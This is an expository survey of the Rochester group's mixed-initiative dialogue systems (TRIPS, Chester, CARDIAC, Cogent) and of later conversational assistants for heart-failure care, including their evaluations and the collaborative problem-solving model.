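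In *Towards Intelligent Collaborative Assistants*, Ferguson, Allen and colleagues also describe a router that found paths for the vehicles using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. It accepted constraints such as "via Calypso", "along the coast" or "avoiding highways". Within the planner itself, the decomposer used domain-specific knowledge, while the temporal reasoning beneath it was domain-independent.

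A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Allen and Ferguson did not require this of TRIPS, because they expected a user and the system to be able to work towards a plan together when the planner failed alone. However, TRIPS had to be able to represent, check and extend a correct plan that a user gave it. A user can therefore lead TRIPS to a plan that it would not have found alone, but when the planner misses a solution, the user has to think of one.

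Ferguson and Allen argued in 1999 that planning from scratch was not the most important part of TRIPS. They thought that even if users could state all their goals in advance, finding a plan might take too long, and the best hope was an approximate plan that the user and the system would refine together.

Allen and Ferguson compare their approach with Karen Myers's work on advisable planning, in which a person specifies constraints on the solution and the planner then finds a plan. Both approaches let a person influence the result, but in TRIPS the person also helps build the plan piece by piece and can supply steps directly.

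### Keeping changes small

Allen and Ferguson followed the principle of minimal change in deciding how TRIPS should handle a new goal. They rejected adding the goal to the old ones and solving the whole problem again, as a conventional planner can, because this was likely to be slow and usually failed to preserve the existing plan. If TRIPS computed a new optimum after every remark, the entire plan might change each time, which would confuse and frustrate the user.

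The theory of shared plans suggests a further reason, since two parties share a plan only while both know what is in it. If the user asks for one more bus and TRIPS rearranges six other journeys, the user no longer knows the plan they supposedly agreed to and has to inspect it all again before making another suggestion.

TRIPS therefore tried to change as little of the plan as possible. Suppose that truck one is taking people from Abyss to Delta while a helicopter brings others from Barnacle, and the user adds a stop for the truck. TRIPS first tries to add the new steps while keeping every existing step, the order of those steps, and the assumptions that connect them. It can put new steps between old ones as long as it does not break any of these connections. If the truck has time for the extra stop, the rest of the plan stays the same.

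If this fails, TRIPS reopens only the task the user is extending. It can then change the order of the truck's stops, but the helicopter flights stay fixed. It reconsiders the whole plan only if that fails too, and the new plan may be substantially different.

In Allen and Ferguson's experience, the vast majority of extensions fitted without disturbing the existing plan. TRIPS handled other changes in a similar way. The task decomposer identified what to remove and described the situation that would result, and the plan establisher then added the new parts. The prototype could make only a limited range of such changes, but they covered most of what users tried to do.

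Because TRIPS changes the existing plan as little as possible when the user adds a goal, the result can be slower than a plan made with all the goals known from the start. If the user mentions Barnacle only after TRIPS has assigned the helicopter elsewhere, TRIPS may send a truck on a long journey even though swapping the two vehicles would save hours. The user could ask for the swap, but would first have to notice that it would help. Allen and Ferguson do not report how much time their method lost in this way.

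Allen and Ferguson do not describe TRIPS asking for permission before it reconsiders the whole plan. Users would see the new plan on the map and timeline, and could undo the change if they disliked it. But they would have to find the differences themselves, and the differences would be greatest when TRIPS had been unable to preserve what they had agreed to.

### How well it worked

Allen and Ferguson report that untrained users of the prototype had a good chance of making a useful evacuation plan that met the goals. But they were generally no faster than they would have been with a human partner who had the same information as TRIPS.

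Allen and Ferguson do not say how many people took part, how often they succeeded or how long they took, so the result is weaker evidence than the TRAINS-95 experiment. TRIPS would have been impressive if it matched a human partner, but "no faster" could also mean much slower.

At the start of the paper, Allen and Ferguson expected people and machines to find better solutions together than either could alone, and to plan faster together even when a person could eventually make an equally good plan. Testing these ideas would require comparing joint planning with people planning alone and with the planner running alone, on problems hard enough to show a difference. Comparing TRIPS to a human partner does not test them.

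One of the main causes of failure was that users often suggested actions without stating their goals. Suppose a user says "Send truck one to Bath" because there are people to collect there. TRIPS can add the journey to the plan, but unless it infers the purpose, its record of the objectives will not include collecting those people. If the user then says "Use a helicopter instead", TRIPS has no record of what the helicopter must accomplish. It also cannot apply its test for whether a change of destination affects the goal. These gaps kept users from changing some plans as they wished.

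This failure is a problem for a system meant to let people start wherever they like. People often start with a step and don't mention the goal because it seems obvious, and a human partner would usually guess it. TRIPS could act on the first request, and the missing goal caused trouble only later, when the user wanted to change something.

### Airlifts and emergencies

Pacifica was a small, fictional island. To see whether TRIPS could work with a planner built for a real organization, the group connected it to the CAMPS Mission Planner, an interactive tool for scheduling US Air Force airlifts. The University of Rochester's *The Airlift Domain* describes the resulting prototype, which dates from around 2000.

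The Mission Planner took lists, sometimes thousands of entries long, of cargo and passengers to move between airports and produced detailed flight schedules in seconds or minutes. Users normally operated it with a keyboard, a mouse and a series of dialog windows. In the combined prototype, they could say which problem they wanted to work on, ask what aircraft it would need, suggest particular ones and get explanations when something went wrong. A second program managed the aircraft available from different bases.

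The developers built the first version in about three months. The conversational parts of TRIPS adapted fairly easily, needing only small additions to the vocabulary and language understanding. Most of the work went into enabling the airlift programs to exchange messages with TRIPS and writing a new problem-solving manager, which translated between what users said and what those programs could do. The developers judged speech to be in many ways easier and more natural than the windows, but the published description includes no measurements of users' performance.

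The group also collected conversations to study how people planned together on harder problems than those in the TRAINS recordings. In 20 sessions, pairs of people handled emergencies in a simplified version of Monroe County. The group was also developing a version of TRIPS for the county. The University of Rochester's *The Monroe Corpus* reports that the sessions lasted 20 minutes on average, compared with four and a half for TRAINS-93.

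One of the eight tasks resembles Pacifica. A storm is approaching, and 135 people have to leave three places along a lakeshore before the shore floods in three hours. One person is ill and needs a hospital, and another cannot ride a bus. The planners have three school buses, a helicopter and two medical crews without their own transport. Each bus has 30 seats, so the other 133 people make up at least five busloads.

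The researchers gave the task to one participant but told the other that they would have final control over the solution and would have to summarize the plan. When a pair finished, the researchers sometimes made the pair replan by adding new information. According to the University of Rochester, a typical person could not understand and complete even the simplest task alone in ten minutes. The conversations had more mixed initiative than those in earlier collections, partly because the researchers strongly encouraged the participants to act as equals.

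The recordings also show how hard it can be to tell when two people have agreed on a step. In a University of Rochester transcript, before the exchange about three helicopter trips and an ambulance for the marketplace, the first speaker says that they obviously need to send an ambulance there, and the partner answers "yeah". The partner might have meant that they agreed, or only that they had heard and understood. The partner later proposes sending an ambulance right away. A system that had immediately added the ambulance to the plan would have had to recognize that this proposal was about when it should leave, not a request for a second one.

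### The five-year forecast

Allen and Ferguson ultimately wanted an untrained person working with TRIPS to solve problems faster and better than two people working together. In 2002 they thought this was feasible within five years. The forecast was ambitious, since TRIPS did not yet make people any faster than a human partner did.

Progress was slower than they had hoped. In 2005, Ferguson helped organize a workshop on mixed-initiative planning at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling. The organizers wrote that few successful systems had reached practical use. Researchers still had to find out where such systems would add the most value, how to get users to accept them and how to measure their effect on planning. The lack of practical use does not directly settle the forecast, because a system can beat pairs of people in a laboratory without anyone adopting it. But the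 open questions suggest that the field had not yet agreed on how to show that joint planning was better.

*Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2006) likewise describes research in the area as still in its infancy but with great promise. In their own 2006 article, Ferguson and Allen report no comparison in which a person working with their system outperformed two people. They say evaluation needs more work, partly because users are unpredictable, and that users often care more about being able to revise a result and examine its details than about computing power.

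By then Ferguson and Allen were applying their approach to office work, teams of software agents and personal health care. For health care, the group reused parts of TRIPS in systems that talked to patients about their medicines and symptoms.

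## Chester and CARDIAC: medication advice and heart-failure check-ups at home

In the Rochester group's health-care systems, the user was a patient at home, and a misunderstanding could do real harm.

Many patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. A review cited by the group found average compliance of 71% for drugs taken once a day and 51% for drugs taken four times a day. A talking pill bottle can remind a patient to take a pill, but it can't tell someone who was out and missed a dose whether to take two pills now.

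*Chester* (Allen, Ferguson and colleagues, 2006) describes a prototype assistant for questions like this. The assistant, also known as the Medication Advisor, appears on screen as an animated pill that patients talk to.

### From an aspirin to a headache

The group demonstrated Chester with a conversation they had written with medical colleagues. In it, an elderly woman takes Celebrex for arthritis and another medicine, Prinivil. She wakes up with a headache and asks, "Can I take an aspirin?"

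The question about aspirin has the same form as "Can I take a Celebrex?", but Chester treats the two differently. The user has a prescription for Celebrex, so a question about taking one is probably about her schedule. She has no prescription for aspirin, so Chester interprets that question as a request to evaluate a plan in which she takes it. Chester checks her prescriptions against its record of drug interactions, finds that Celebrex interacts with aspirin, and tells her no.

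Chester also tries to infer the purpose of her plan, which she has not stated and does not seem to expect it to work out. Its plan library stores objectives that patients may have and ways to achieve them. There, taking an over-the-counter drug is a step towards relieving a symptom. She may therefore have a symptom, but one question is not enough evidence for Chester to act on.

Next she asks, "Could Celebrex cause headaches?" A program that only looked up facts would answer no and stop there. Chester connects this question with the previous one and infers that, because aspirin relieves headaches, she may have a headache she is trying to treat. It then checks whether a headache would call for any action. Here it would, because another of her medicines can cause severe headaches, which she would have to report to her doctor immediately. Chester therefore answers her question and takes the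 initiative by asking, "Do you have a headache?"

She says yes and rates it one on a scale of one to five. Chester tells her that her doctor allows Tylenol for mild headaches, and she says she will try it. If the headache had been severe, Chester would have told her to call the doctor.

This exchange is a small example of joint planning. The patient proposes aspirin, Chester rejects it and proposes Tylenol, and she accepts. TRIPS had trouble when users did not state their goals, but here Chester infers the patient's goal from the action she proposes and can then offer another way to achieve it.

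But when Chester suggests Tylenol, it does not tell the patient that headaches are an expected side effect of Prinivil. She accepts the Tylenol and learns this only because she asks about Prinivil later in the conversation.

Chester could infer her goal because its developers had given it few goals to choose from. Ferguson, Allen and colleagues (*The Medication Advisor Project*, 2002) had expected patients to have fairly few goals, but they found many in a list of common questions about medicines, including adding a drug to a schedule, working out whether a symptom was a side effect, and learning what a medical term meant. They encoded only some of these.

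Allen and colleagues planned to handle more goals by having a fast statistical program pick out a few likely ones for a slower program to examine. They tested the statistical program in other domains, allowing it three guesses at a time. In simulated emergency planning, with 10 kinds of goal, 96.4% of its predictions were correct, but it often made no prediction, so it was right in only 67.5% of all cases. With real users of the Linux operating system and 19 kinds of goal, these figures fell to 68.8% and 38.7%. The drop may be due to the larger number of goals or the less orderly behavior of real people.

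### Limits on Chester's authority

Chester makes no medical decisions, according to Allen and colleagues. It helps patients follow instructions they already have, and it presents only what is explicit in those instructions or in the information about their medicines. If it tells a patient that she can take aspirin, that permission must be in the doctor's instructions.

Chester also displays the words it recognized so that the patient can spot mistakes. It asks her to clarify or confirm before going on unless it is highly confident in its interpretation. The developers suggested that patients should always be able to reach a human caregiver, for example by pressing 0 on the telephone.

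The rule about repeating only existing information is hard to apply to drug interactions. The developers took their drug information from MedlinePlus, a US government website that describes medicines in plain English. A program could extract brand names and doses, but a person had to interpret the interactions. One page included a warning that taking troleandomycin with either of two antihistamines may cause heart problems, but gave no safe interval between doses. In such cases, Ferguson and colleagues assumed the warning applied to drugs taken at the same time, which they interpreted as within a couple of hours.

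A patient would take Chester's answer as drug information, although part of it came from an assumption the developers had made. Allen and colleagues acknowledged that such assumptions would need more formal oversight before deployment.

### Drug rules and pill times

Each interaction rule gives the conditions for applying it and any restriction on the prescription, such as needing a doctor's permission. For each side effect, the rule also records how often it occurs, how serious it is and how the patient should respond. Chester can use this information to advise a patient who reports a symptom.

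A rule's conditions combine three kinds of event: having a medical condition, taking a substance and doing an activity. A rule can cover driving after taking an antihistamine, or having taken a particular drug at any time in the past two weeks. A substance can change how likely or how severe an event is, or how well another medicine works. The developers needed all of these effects because salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin, can make gout worse and weaken some gout medicines.

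Ferguson and colleagues scheduled doses by dividing the day into half-hour units numbered 0 to 47. They set the permitted times relative to events such as meals. If an event happens at unit *t*, the constraint (event *S* *E*) permits a dose from *t* + *S* to *t* + *E*. The letters L and R stand for the start and end of the day.

Suppose a patient must take a medicine at least an hour before or after lunch, and at least two hours before going to bed. The constraint is

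[(lunch L −2) or (lunch 2 R)] and (bedtime L −4)

If lunch is at noon (unit 24) and bedtime is at 10 p.m. (unit 44), the patient can take the medicine up to about 11 a.m. (units 0 to 22) or between about 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. (units 26 to 40).

The scheduler was to list the permitted times for every dose. It would then remove times that put two doses of one medicine too close together or caused a clash between medicines, and search the remaining times for a combination that worked. It would first try any times that the patient preferred or that were preferable for the medicine, and relax these preferences only where necessary.

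The prototype that Allen and colleagues described four years later was more limited. It could check a schedule against the prescriptions, but it did not have to produce the best schedule, such as the one with the fewest pill times a day. It could also check some changes that a patient proposed, but it had no general method for adjusting a schedule after a missed dose, one of the problems that had motivated the project.

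Chester's database covered only 10 medicines, while MedlinePlus covered more than 9,000. Allen and colleagues wrote that the prototype was far from ready for real use, and they had not yet tested whether patients could use it or whether it improved their health.

### Moving TRIPS to medicine

The group also used Chester to test how much of a dialogue system they could reuse when the subject changed. They started with a general grammar and a vocabulary of about 3,000 common English words, then added the names of medicines, symptoms and illnesses, and some new meanings for familiar words. For example, "take" usually means moving something in a transport system, as in "Take the oranges to Avon", but it usually means swallowing something in a conversation about medicines.

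The programs that reason about a subject also need their own categories. The transport programs, for example, classed people as a kind of cargo. The group kept a single general representation of what users said and wrote rules to translate it into each application's categories. The medical model had 182 concepts, and 95 rules connected it to the general representation.

These rules also helped the parser decide which meanings to try first. In one test, the parser had to pick the best of 50 word sequences from the speech recognizer. With the medical rules, it was 1.7 times faster and made half as many errors.

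The group separately tested the grammar on five conversations between people about medicines. After they added missing vocabulary but left the grammar unchanged, the parser produced a complete and correct analysis for 70% of 294 utterances. Allen and colleagues considered this a lower bound, since the correct analysis might have been the parser's second or third choice. Chester could also work with fragments. The speakers were talking to each other, so the result does not show how well Chester would understand a patient speaking to a machine.

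Some everyday expressions needed extra rules. A patient who says "take my prescription" means the medicine, but the scheduler cannot schedule a prescription. The developers wrote rules that replaced the prescription with the medicine it was for, while the parser still rejected "take my shoe".

Speech recognition was harder to adapt. Of 1,357 different words on seven MedlinePlus pages, 39% were missing from the group's pronunciation dictionary. A program that guessed pronunciations from spelling was right for more than 70% of general vocabulary, but its first guess was right for only 22 to 25% of the medical words. Patients might also pronounce a drug's name in their own way.

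Allen and colleagues spent most of their effort on the drug knowledge and the programs that reasoned about it, including the scheduler. Their results suggest that a new subject requires relatively little work on language, apart from pronunciation. But developers would still have to build the medical part, and Chester's covered only ten drugs.

### CARDIAC's list of things to agree on

The group's next medical assistant, CARDIAC (2009), was for people with chronic heart failure, who have to watch for signs such as swelling and shortness of breath. Close monitoring by a nurse can keep some of these patients out of the hospital, but there are too few nurses to monitor them all. CARDIAC was meant to do regular check-ups by asking patients about their weight, symptoms, medicines, diet and exercise.

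In *CARDIAC*, Ferguson, Allen and colleagues wrote the interview as a list of things the patient and the system should agree on. For each one, CARDIAC checks what it has on record and whether the patient is likely to know the answer. A patient can tell whether she has any swelling, so CARDIAC asks her. If a networked scale has already supplied her weight, CARDIAC can tell her the figure. The group had used a similar method to settle the budget for the projector.

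If a patient volunteers information that makes sense in the context of the interview, CARDIAC records it and doesn't ask for it later. In one sample conversation, CARDIAC asks a patient whether he knows his weight. He says yes, so CARDIAC has to ask what it is. In *Speech Recognition in a Dialog System for Patient Health Monitoring*, Galescu, Allen and colleagues give another version in which he replies "Yes two sixty", and CARDIAC goes straight to confirming the number.

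If the patient steps on the scale after CARDIAC has asked for his weight, the reading likewise answers the question. Developers do not have to write extra instructions for volunteered answers or for the scale, because CARDIAC only has to reach agreement, however the information arrives. But the researchers simulated the scale rather than using a real one.

A patient who knew what information CARDIAC needed could begin by describing how she was, and it would ask only about what she had left out. First-time users usually waited for its questions and answered only those. The prototype could abandon an item, but patients could not yet explicitly change the topic.

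CARDIAC collects information for care but does little planning. The patient and the system agree on facts, such as the patient's weight, without deciding what to do about them. The patients were already following self-care guidelines, and Ferguson and colleagues saw the interview as a first step towards a system that would help with decisions based on those guidelines.

### Speech errors among fourteen patients

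Galescu and colleagues tested CARDIAC with eight men and six women who had chronic heart failure. Each patient answered 20 practice questions and then completed a check-up. During the check-up, the speech recognition word error rate was under 21% for nine patients and above 30% for the other five.

Galescu and colleagues estimated that CARDIAC would be usable up to an error rate of about 20 to 25%. Beyond that, it would probably fail to collect the information or, worse, collect it inaccurately. They concluded that its speech recognition could handle nine of the 14 patients and doubted that small improvements would make it usable for the other five.

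TRAINS-95 had worked for most participants with an error rate of about 30%, but they could see on the map when the system had misunderstood a route. CARDIAC asked patients to confirm some answers, especially numbers, but an uncaught error could put a false symptom in the patient's record.

The check-ups contained only 755 words, or about 54 per patient, so one more error could raise a patient's rate by nearly two percentage points. The gap between the two groups is too large for an error or two to change the overall result. But 14 people are too few to estimate what share of heart-failure patients could use CARDIAC.

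The average error rate for men was half that for women, even though the women's utterances were shorter and contained fewer words missing from the system's vocabulary. Galescu and colleagues blamed the recognizer's model of speech sounds, which came from broadcast news, and proposed adapting it to each patient. When the recognizer produced the correct sentence at all, that sentence was usually among its seven best guesses, but CARDIAC used only the top guess in this test.

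To test whether CARDIAC understood what patients reported, as well as recognizing their words, the researchers built a website where nurse practitioners could listen to the interviews and record their own interpretations for comparison with the system's. Both 2009 papers describe this comparison as still in progress. Early observations suggested reasonable accuracy, and most patients thought the system was easy to use, but no later result appears to have been published.

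### A heart-failure assistant compared with ChatGPT

People with heart failure usually have to limit their salt. *Conversational Assistants to support Heart Failure Patients* (Tayal, Salunke and colleagues, 2025) compares two voice assistants that answered questions about the salt in food. The researchers built the first, which used a neural network to identify the food, how it was cooked and the amount. It then used rules to look up the salt content in a US government database and do the arithmetic. The second used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, with access to the same database and instructions to behave as much like the first as possible.

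Twenty African American patients with heart failure used both assistants in their hospital rooms, in random order, and asked each about the same foods. Both assistants used the same speech recognizer.

| Measure | Rule-and-network assistant | ChatGPT-based assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a salt value, right or wrong | 84% | 62% |
| Gave the correct value | 37% | 24% |
| Word error rate | 48.3% | 41% |
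| Average words per reply | 14.5 | 54.5 |
| Average turns | 3.6 | 3 |
| Patients who preferred it | 11 | 9 |

The rule-and-network assistant gave more answers, and more correct ones, than the ChatGPT-based assistant, but it was often worse at understanding the question. It identified the weight of the food correctly 29 times and incorrectly 56 times, while the ChatGPT-based assistant did so correctly 59 times and incorrectly five times. The ChatGPT-based assistant better handled patients' descriptions of portions, such as "forkfuls" or a hot dog compared to a cellphone. When the rule-and-network assistant could not determine the weight, it assumed 100 grams, which let it answer more often, but the patient might have eaten much more or less.

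The accuracy figures also depend on what counted as correct. The right answer was the salt value of the first food in the database that matched the required details, and the rule-and-network assistant chose its answers the same way. An assistant that chose a different but equally suitable entry could therefore score lower. Tayal and colleagues couldn't tell which data the ChatGPT-based assistant had used.

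That assistant was also harder to control. Tayal and colleagues told it to keep its replies within 40 words and not to mention the database. Its replies averaged 54.5 words, and 38.5% of them mentioned the database, often to say that a food was missing. In one exchange it repeatedly asked a patient for the weight of a sausage in grams, and the patient answered in milligrams.

The error rates are far above Galescu and colleagues' limit for CARDIAC, even though the recognizer was much newer. The comparison is rough because Tayal and colleagues worked in noisy hospital rooms with patients who were sometimes in pain. Still, a newer recognizer alone did not solve the problem there.

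Tayal and colleagues recommended combining the two approaches, and reached the same conclusion in a later version of the paper, *Conversational Assistants to Support Patients with Heart Failure* (2026). Neither assistant plans a diet with the patient, though both comment on whether a food is a good choice as well as reporting a number.

### Phone calls and changes of medicine

A more recent system resembles CARDIAC but was tested for much longer. *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) describes a study in which it phoned 86 outpatients every week, while 40 others received usual care. The system asked about symptoms and vital signs and sent alerts to nurses, who decided what to do.

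Patients completed 3,919 of 4,272 scheduled calls, or 91.7%. The calls produced 1,962 alerts, which led to 648 actions. Most of these actions were calls from nurses, and 7.9% were changes of medicine. The work took nurses 2.4 minutes per patient each week.

After 12 months, the rate of death or hospitalization for heart failure in the group that received calls was 39% of the rate under usual care (95% confidence interval 16% to 96%). One patient who received calls (1.2%) and four of the others (10%) died of cardiovascular causes. But the researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study shows that patients will keep answering such calls, but it provides only weak evidence that the calls save lives.

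In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) used automated calls in a randomized trial for people with an irregular heartbeat. *Patient Perspectives on Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management* explains that here too, certain answers triggered an alert to staff. Like CARDIAC, the system collects information and leaves decisions about care to people.

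*Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes the ASSIST-HF trial of a different kind of assistant, one that does propose treatment. In the trial, 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure received either usual care or care guided by the assistant, which was built on GPT-4. Every two weeks, staff without medical training asked patients scripted questions and entered the answers and test results, so patients did not talk to the assistant themselves.

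The assistant searched treatment guidelines and recommended starting, increasing or postponing particular drugs. If it found warning signs, such as chest pain or high potassium, it had to withhold any dose increase and recommend that a clinician take over. A cardiologist reviewed every recommendation immediately and could accept, change or reject it.

After 12 weeks, patients in the assistant's group were closer to the recommended drug treatment and had had fewer hospital stays than those under usual care. Navarese and colleagues reported no safety disagreements between the assistant and the cardiologist. But patients in the assistant's group had a visit every two weeks, while visits under usual care depended on need and available appointments. The more frequent visits alone might have sped up medication changes, and Navarese and colleagues list such visits among the ways their approach was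 meant to work.

ASSIST-HF is closer to joint planning than CARDIAC, because the assistant proposes steps and the cardiologist decides whether to adopt them. The cardiologist has no contact with the patient during the visit, and staff tell the patient about the new treatment once the cardiologist has approved it. But in Chester's dialogue, the patient herself proposed a remedy and decided whether to try the alternative.

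## The reusable dialogue shell: separating conversation from subject matter

Chester reused the grammar and most of the everyday vocabulary from TRIPS, but its developers still had to write new rules for what a patient might mean by a question. The Rochester group wanted to avoid writing such rules for every application, so they set out to build a dialogue shell, a reusable package of language understanding and dialogue management. Other developers could then attach programs that reason about their own domains.

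Beinborn's *Collaborative Problem Solving*, a set of student seminar slides on the group's work, lists two hypotheses behind this aim. The first is that practical tasks require far less conversational skill than general conversation does. The second is that most of the difficulty in practical conversations does not depend on the task. If both are right, one program could manage conversations about ambulances and about pills, provided it had a general description of how people solve problems together. Allen, Blaylock and Ferguson proposed such a description in 2002 and called it the collaborative problem-solving model.

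### Objects, slots and acts

Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson (2003), in *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, treat each remark as an attempt to change a problem-solving state that both parties share. Blaylock and Allen, in *A Collaborative Problem-Solving Model of Dialogue*, gave the model formal definitions in 2005. Their version has six kinds of object:

- an objective, such as evacuating a city
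- a recipe, which is a way of achieving an objective through smaller objectives
- a constraint, which restricts another object
- an evaluation, which records how good an object is for some purpose
- a situation, which is the state of the actual world or a possible one, as far as the parties know it
- a resource, which can be anything else in the domain, from an ambulance to a song title.

The model represents an objective as an action, not as the state the action brings about, so that a single type covers both goals and steps. For example, a developer can adapt the model to freight by defining "ship by train" as a kind of objective with two extra features, an item and a destination, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

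Blaylock and Allen wanted to represent how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. They therefore put a slot wherever the parties have to choose something, and wrapped each candidate in a filler. The main definitions are as follows, where σ can be any type of object:

| Type | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Single slot for σ | IDENTIFIED: a set of candidate fillers; ADOPTED: the chosen filler, if any; CONSTRAINTS: limits on what the parties will consider |
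| Filler for σ | VALUE: the candidate itself; EVALUATIONS: what the parties think of it in this context |
| Objective | RECIPE: a single slot for a recipe |
| Recipe | ACTIONS: a slot for a set of objectives; ACTION-CONSTRAINTS: limits on them, such as their order |

Evaluations belong to the filler because the same ambulance may suit one emergency and not another. The definitions are also recursive because an objective has a slot for a recipe, which consists of further objectives, each with its own recipe slot. One branch of a plan can therefore be complete while another is still empty, as in the theory of SharedPlans.

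A slot for objectives also has a SELECTED list for those the parties are carrying out now and a RELEASED list for those they believe they have achieved. Collaborative problem-solving acts, whose names begin with "c-" for "collaborative", change the contents of these slots.

| Act | Effect on the shared state |
|---|---|
| c-identify | Adds an object to the candidates for a slot |
| c-adopt | Commits the parties to one of the identified candidates |
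| c-abandon | Withdraws that commitment |
| c-select | Starts carrying out an objective |
| c-defer | Stops carrying out an objective for now, without withdrawing the commitment |
| c-release | Ends the commitment to an objective that the parties believe they have achieved |
| c-focus, c-defocus | Adds an object to, or removes it from, a stack that records what the parties are working on |

Because adopting and selecting are separate acts, the model can describe people who start acting before they finish planning. In one of Blaylock and colleagues' examples, a user tells the system, "Send ambulance one to Parma right away." The user is proposing both to commit to the trip and to start it, and the system sends the ambulance before they have chosen a hospital for the victim.

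Neither party can perform any of these collaborative acts alone. Each can perform only interaction acts, which take a collaborative act as their argument. A party can *begin* a proposal, *continue* it by adding or revising something, *complete* it by accepting it without adding anything, or *reject* it. The shared state changes only when one party completes what the other has put forward.

### One ambulance, accepted and rejected

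Blaylock and colleagues give two dialogues in which a user proposes using the same ambulance. In one, the user says "Let's send ambulance 1 to take them to Strong hospital," and the system says "OK." In the other, the user says "Let's use Ambulance one," and the system replies that it is too far away.

| Level | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| User's communicative act | Proposes ambulance one | Proposes ambulance one |
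| User's interaction act | begin (c-adopt (ambulance one)) | begin (c-adopt (ambulance one)) |
| System's interaction act | complete (c-adopt (ambulance one)) | reject (c-adopt (ambulance one)) |
| Resulting collaborative act | c-adopt (ambulance one) | None |
| Shared state | Both are committed to ambulance one | Neither is committed to ambulance one |

The accepted remark contains three proposals, for a recipe, a vehicle and a hospital, and the system's "OK" completes them all. Under the model, the system could instead have accepted the hospital and rejected the ambulance.

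After rejecting ambulance one, the system points out that ambulance two is closer and proposes using it. The user answers, "OK, we'll do that instead." This reply completes the adoption of ambulance two and accepts both evaluations, that the first ambulance is too far away and that the second is closer. The shared state then includes both the new vehicle and the reason for the change.

Blaylock and Allen added a further level for grounding, the process by which speakers make sure they have understood each other. At this level a speaker initiates a contribution, and the hearer can acknowledge it or ask for a repair. An interaction act, such as a proposal, takes effect only once the hearer has acknowledged it. For example, when the system responds to a proposal by saying that ambulance one is too far away, it rejects the proposal but also shows that it understood it.

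Blaylock and Allen apply all the levels to a version of the TRAINS conversation about shipping oranges to Bath by 8 a.m. The user's opening remark begins three acts, which identify the objective, adopt it and put it in focus. The assistant says "okay" to acknowledge these acts and offer to complete them, and the user acknowledges the "okay" by continuing. The objective enters the shared state only after this second acknowledgement. Its destination slot contains Bath, its item slot is empty but restricted to oranges, and the objective as a whole is constrained to finish before 8 a.m.

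The user then starts to suggest getting a boxcar to Corning, but breaks off to check that there are oranges there. The assistant answers only the question. In Blaylock and Allen's analysis, the fact about the oranges enters the shared state, but the suggestion about the boxcar never does.

Later the user says they could move an engine to Dansville instead. This identifies a recipe without adopting it, and the user adds several more steps before asking "how does THAT sound?" The assistant says the train would reach Bath at 7 a.m. The user's "good" accepts this evaluation and proposes adopting the recipe. TRIPS put suggestions straight into the plan, whereas here both parties can work out a whole plan while still treating it as a candidate.

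Blaylock and Allen did this analysis by hand and had not yet built a program that could recognize the acts. Their notation separates hearing a proposal from agreeing to it, whereas "yeah" in the Monroe County recordings could mean either. A program using the notation would still need a way to decide which one a particular "yeah" means. The notation also would not have helped the TRAINS-95 participants whose rejections the system misheard as acceptances, unless someone had noticed the mistake and started a repair.

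### The messages inside Cogent

In the conference talk *Dialogue as Collaborative Problem Solving*, Allen (2017) had in mind open-ended conversations that might need ten turns or more. *Cogent* (Galescu, Teng and colleagues, 2018) presented a shell for building systems that could hold such conversations. The shell combines the TRIPS language software with a dialogue manager based on the collaborative problem-solving model. Its parser had a vocabulary of more than 100,000 words, compared with about 3,000 when the group started work on Chester, and organized the words' meanings under about 4,000 general concepts.

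Cogent has no behavioral agent, the component that sets the system's own goals and determines whether it can accept a proposal. It also has no component for wording most replies. Developers have to supply both, and without them Cogent can do little more than exchange greetings.

The dialogue manager and the behavioral agent work together by exchanging messages. Suppose the user says "Let's build a tower" to a system that can move toy blocks. The first three messages establish a shared objective, and the others concern work on it:

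| Sender | Message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue manager | `(EVALUATE :content (ADOPT :id O1 :what C1 :as (GOAL)))` | Asks whether the agent can commit to the objective |
| Behavioral agent | `(ACCEPTABLE :content (ADOPT :id O1 :what C1 :as (GOAL)))` | Agrees to it |
| Dialogue manager | `(COMMIT :content (ADOPT :id O1 :what C1 :as (GOAL)))` | Declares a joint commitment, which obliges the agent to pursue the objective |
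| Dialogue manager | `WHAT-NEXT`, with O1 as its argument | Lets the agent take the initiative |
| Behavioral agent | `(PROPOSE :content (ADOPT :id O2 :what C2 :as (SUBGOAL :of O1)))` | Suggests a step, such as placing a block on the table |
| Dialogue manager | `COMMIT`, with the content of that proposal | Declares a joint commitment to the step, once the user has agreed |
| Behavioral agent | `(EXECUTION-STATUS :goal O1 :status DONE)` | Reports that the tower is finished |

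O1 is a permanent label for the objective, and C1 points to a description of building a tower. The user showed a willingness to commit by proposing the objective, so only the agent still has to consent. When the agent makes a proposal, the dialogue manager waits for the user's consent instead. The manager also needs the user to agree that the tower is done before it releases the objective. Until then, the agent can report that it is still working or that it is waiting for the user to act.

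If the user asks for a tower of five blue blocks but there are only four, the agent returns REJECTED instead of ACCEPTABLE. It can attach a reason, INSUFFICIENT-RESOURCES, and an alternative it is ready to commit to, such as a tower of four blue blocks. If the user says "OK", the dialogue manager commits to the alternative at once, because both parties have now agreed.

The dialogue manager also relies on the behavioral agent to settle what a remark means. "Can you open the door?" is probably a request, but it may be a question about ability. *Conversational Agents for Complex Collaborative Tasks* (Allen, Galescu and colleagues, 2020) explains that Cogent uses about 100 hand-written rules about English phrasing to list and rank the possible meanings. The dialogue manager submits them to the agent one at a time. If the agent cannot make sense of the first, it returns FAILURE and the manager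 tries the next.

Sometimes the dialogue manager has even less information. When a user building a tower with the system says "I will move the blocks," the manager can determine only that the remark relates to the tower, and it passes the remark to the agent with that vague description. The agent replies that the remark is acceptable and that it changes the objective, which now specifies who will move the blocks.

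The agent can contribute only after the dialogue manager sends it a WHAT-NEXT message, and it may reply with only one update. The manager sends this message once it has handled everything the user has said. If a user says "Let's build a tower" and then "It should be 5 blocks tall," waiting keeps the system from asking about the height before it has processed the second remark. Because the agent sends only one update, the manager doesn't have to choose among many possible contributions, which would often require knowledge of the domain.

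The dialogue manager tracks all this with a network of about 30 states and 120 transitions. Every application uses the same network.

### Six systems and what their developers supplied

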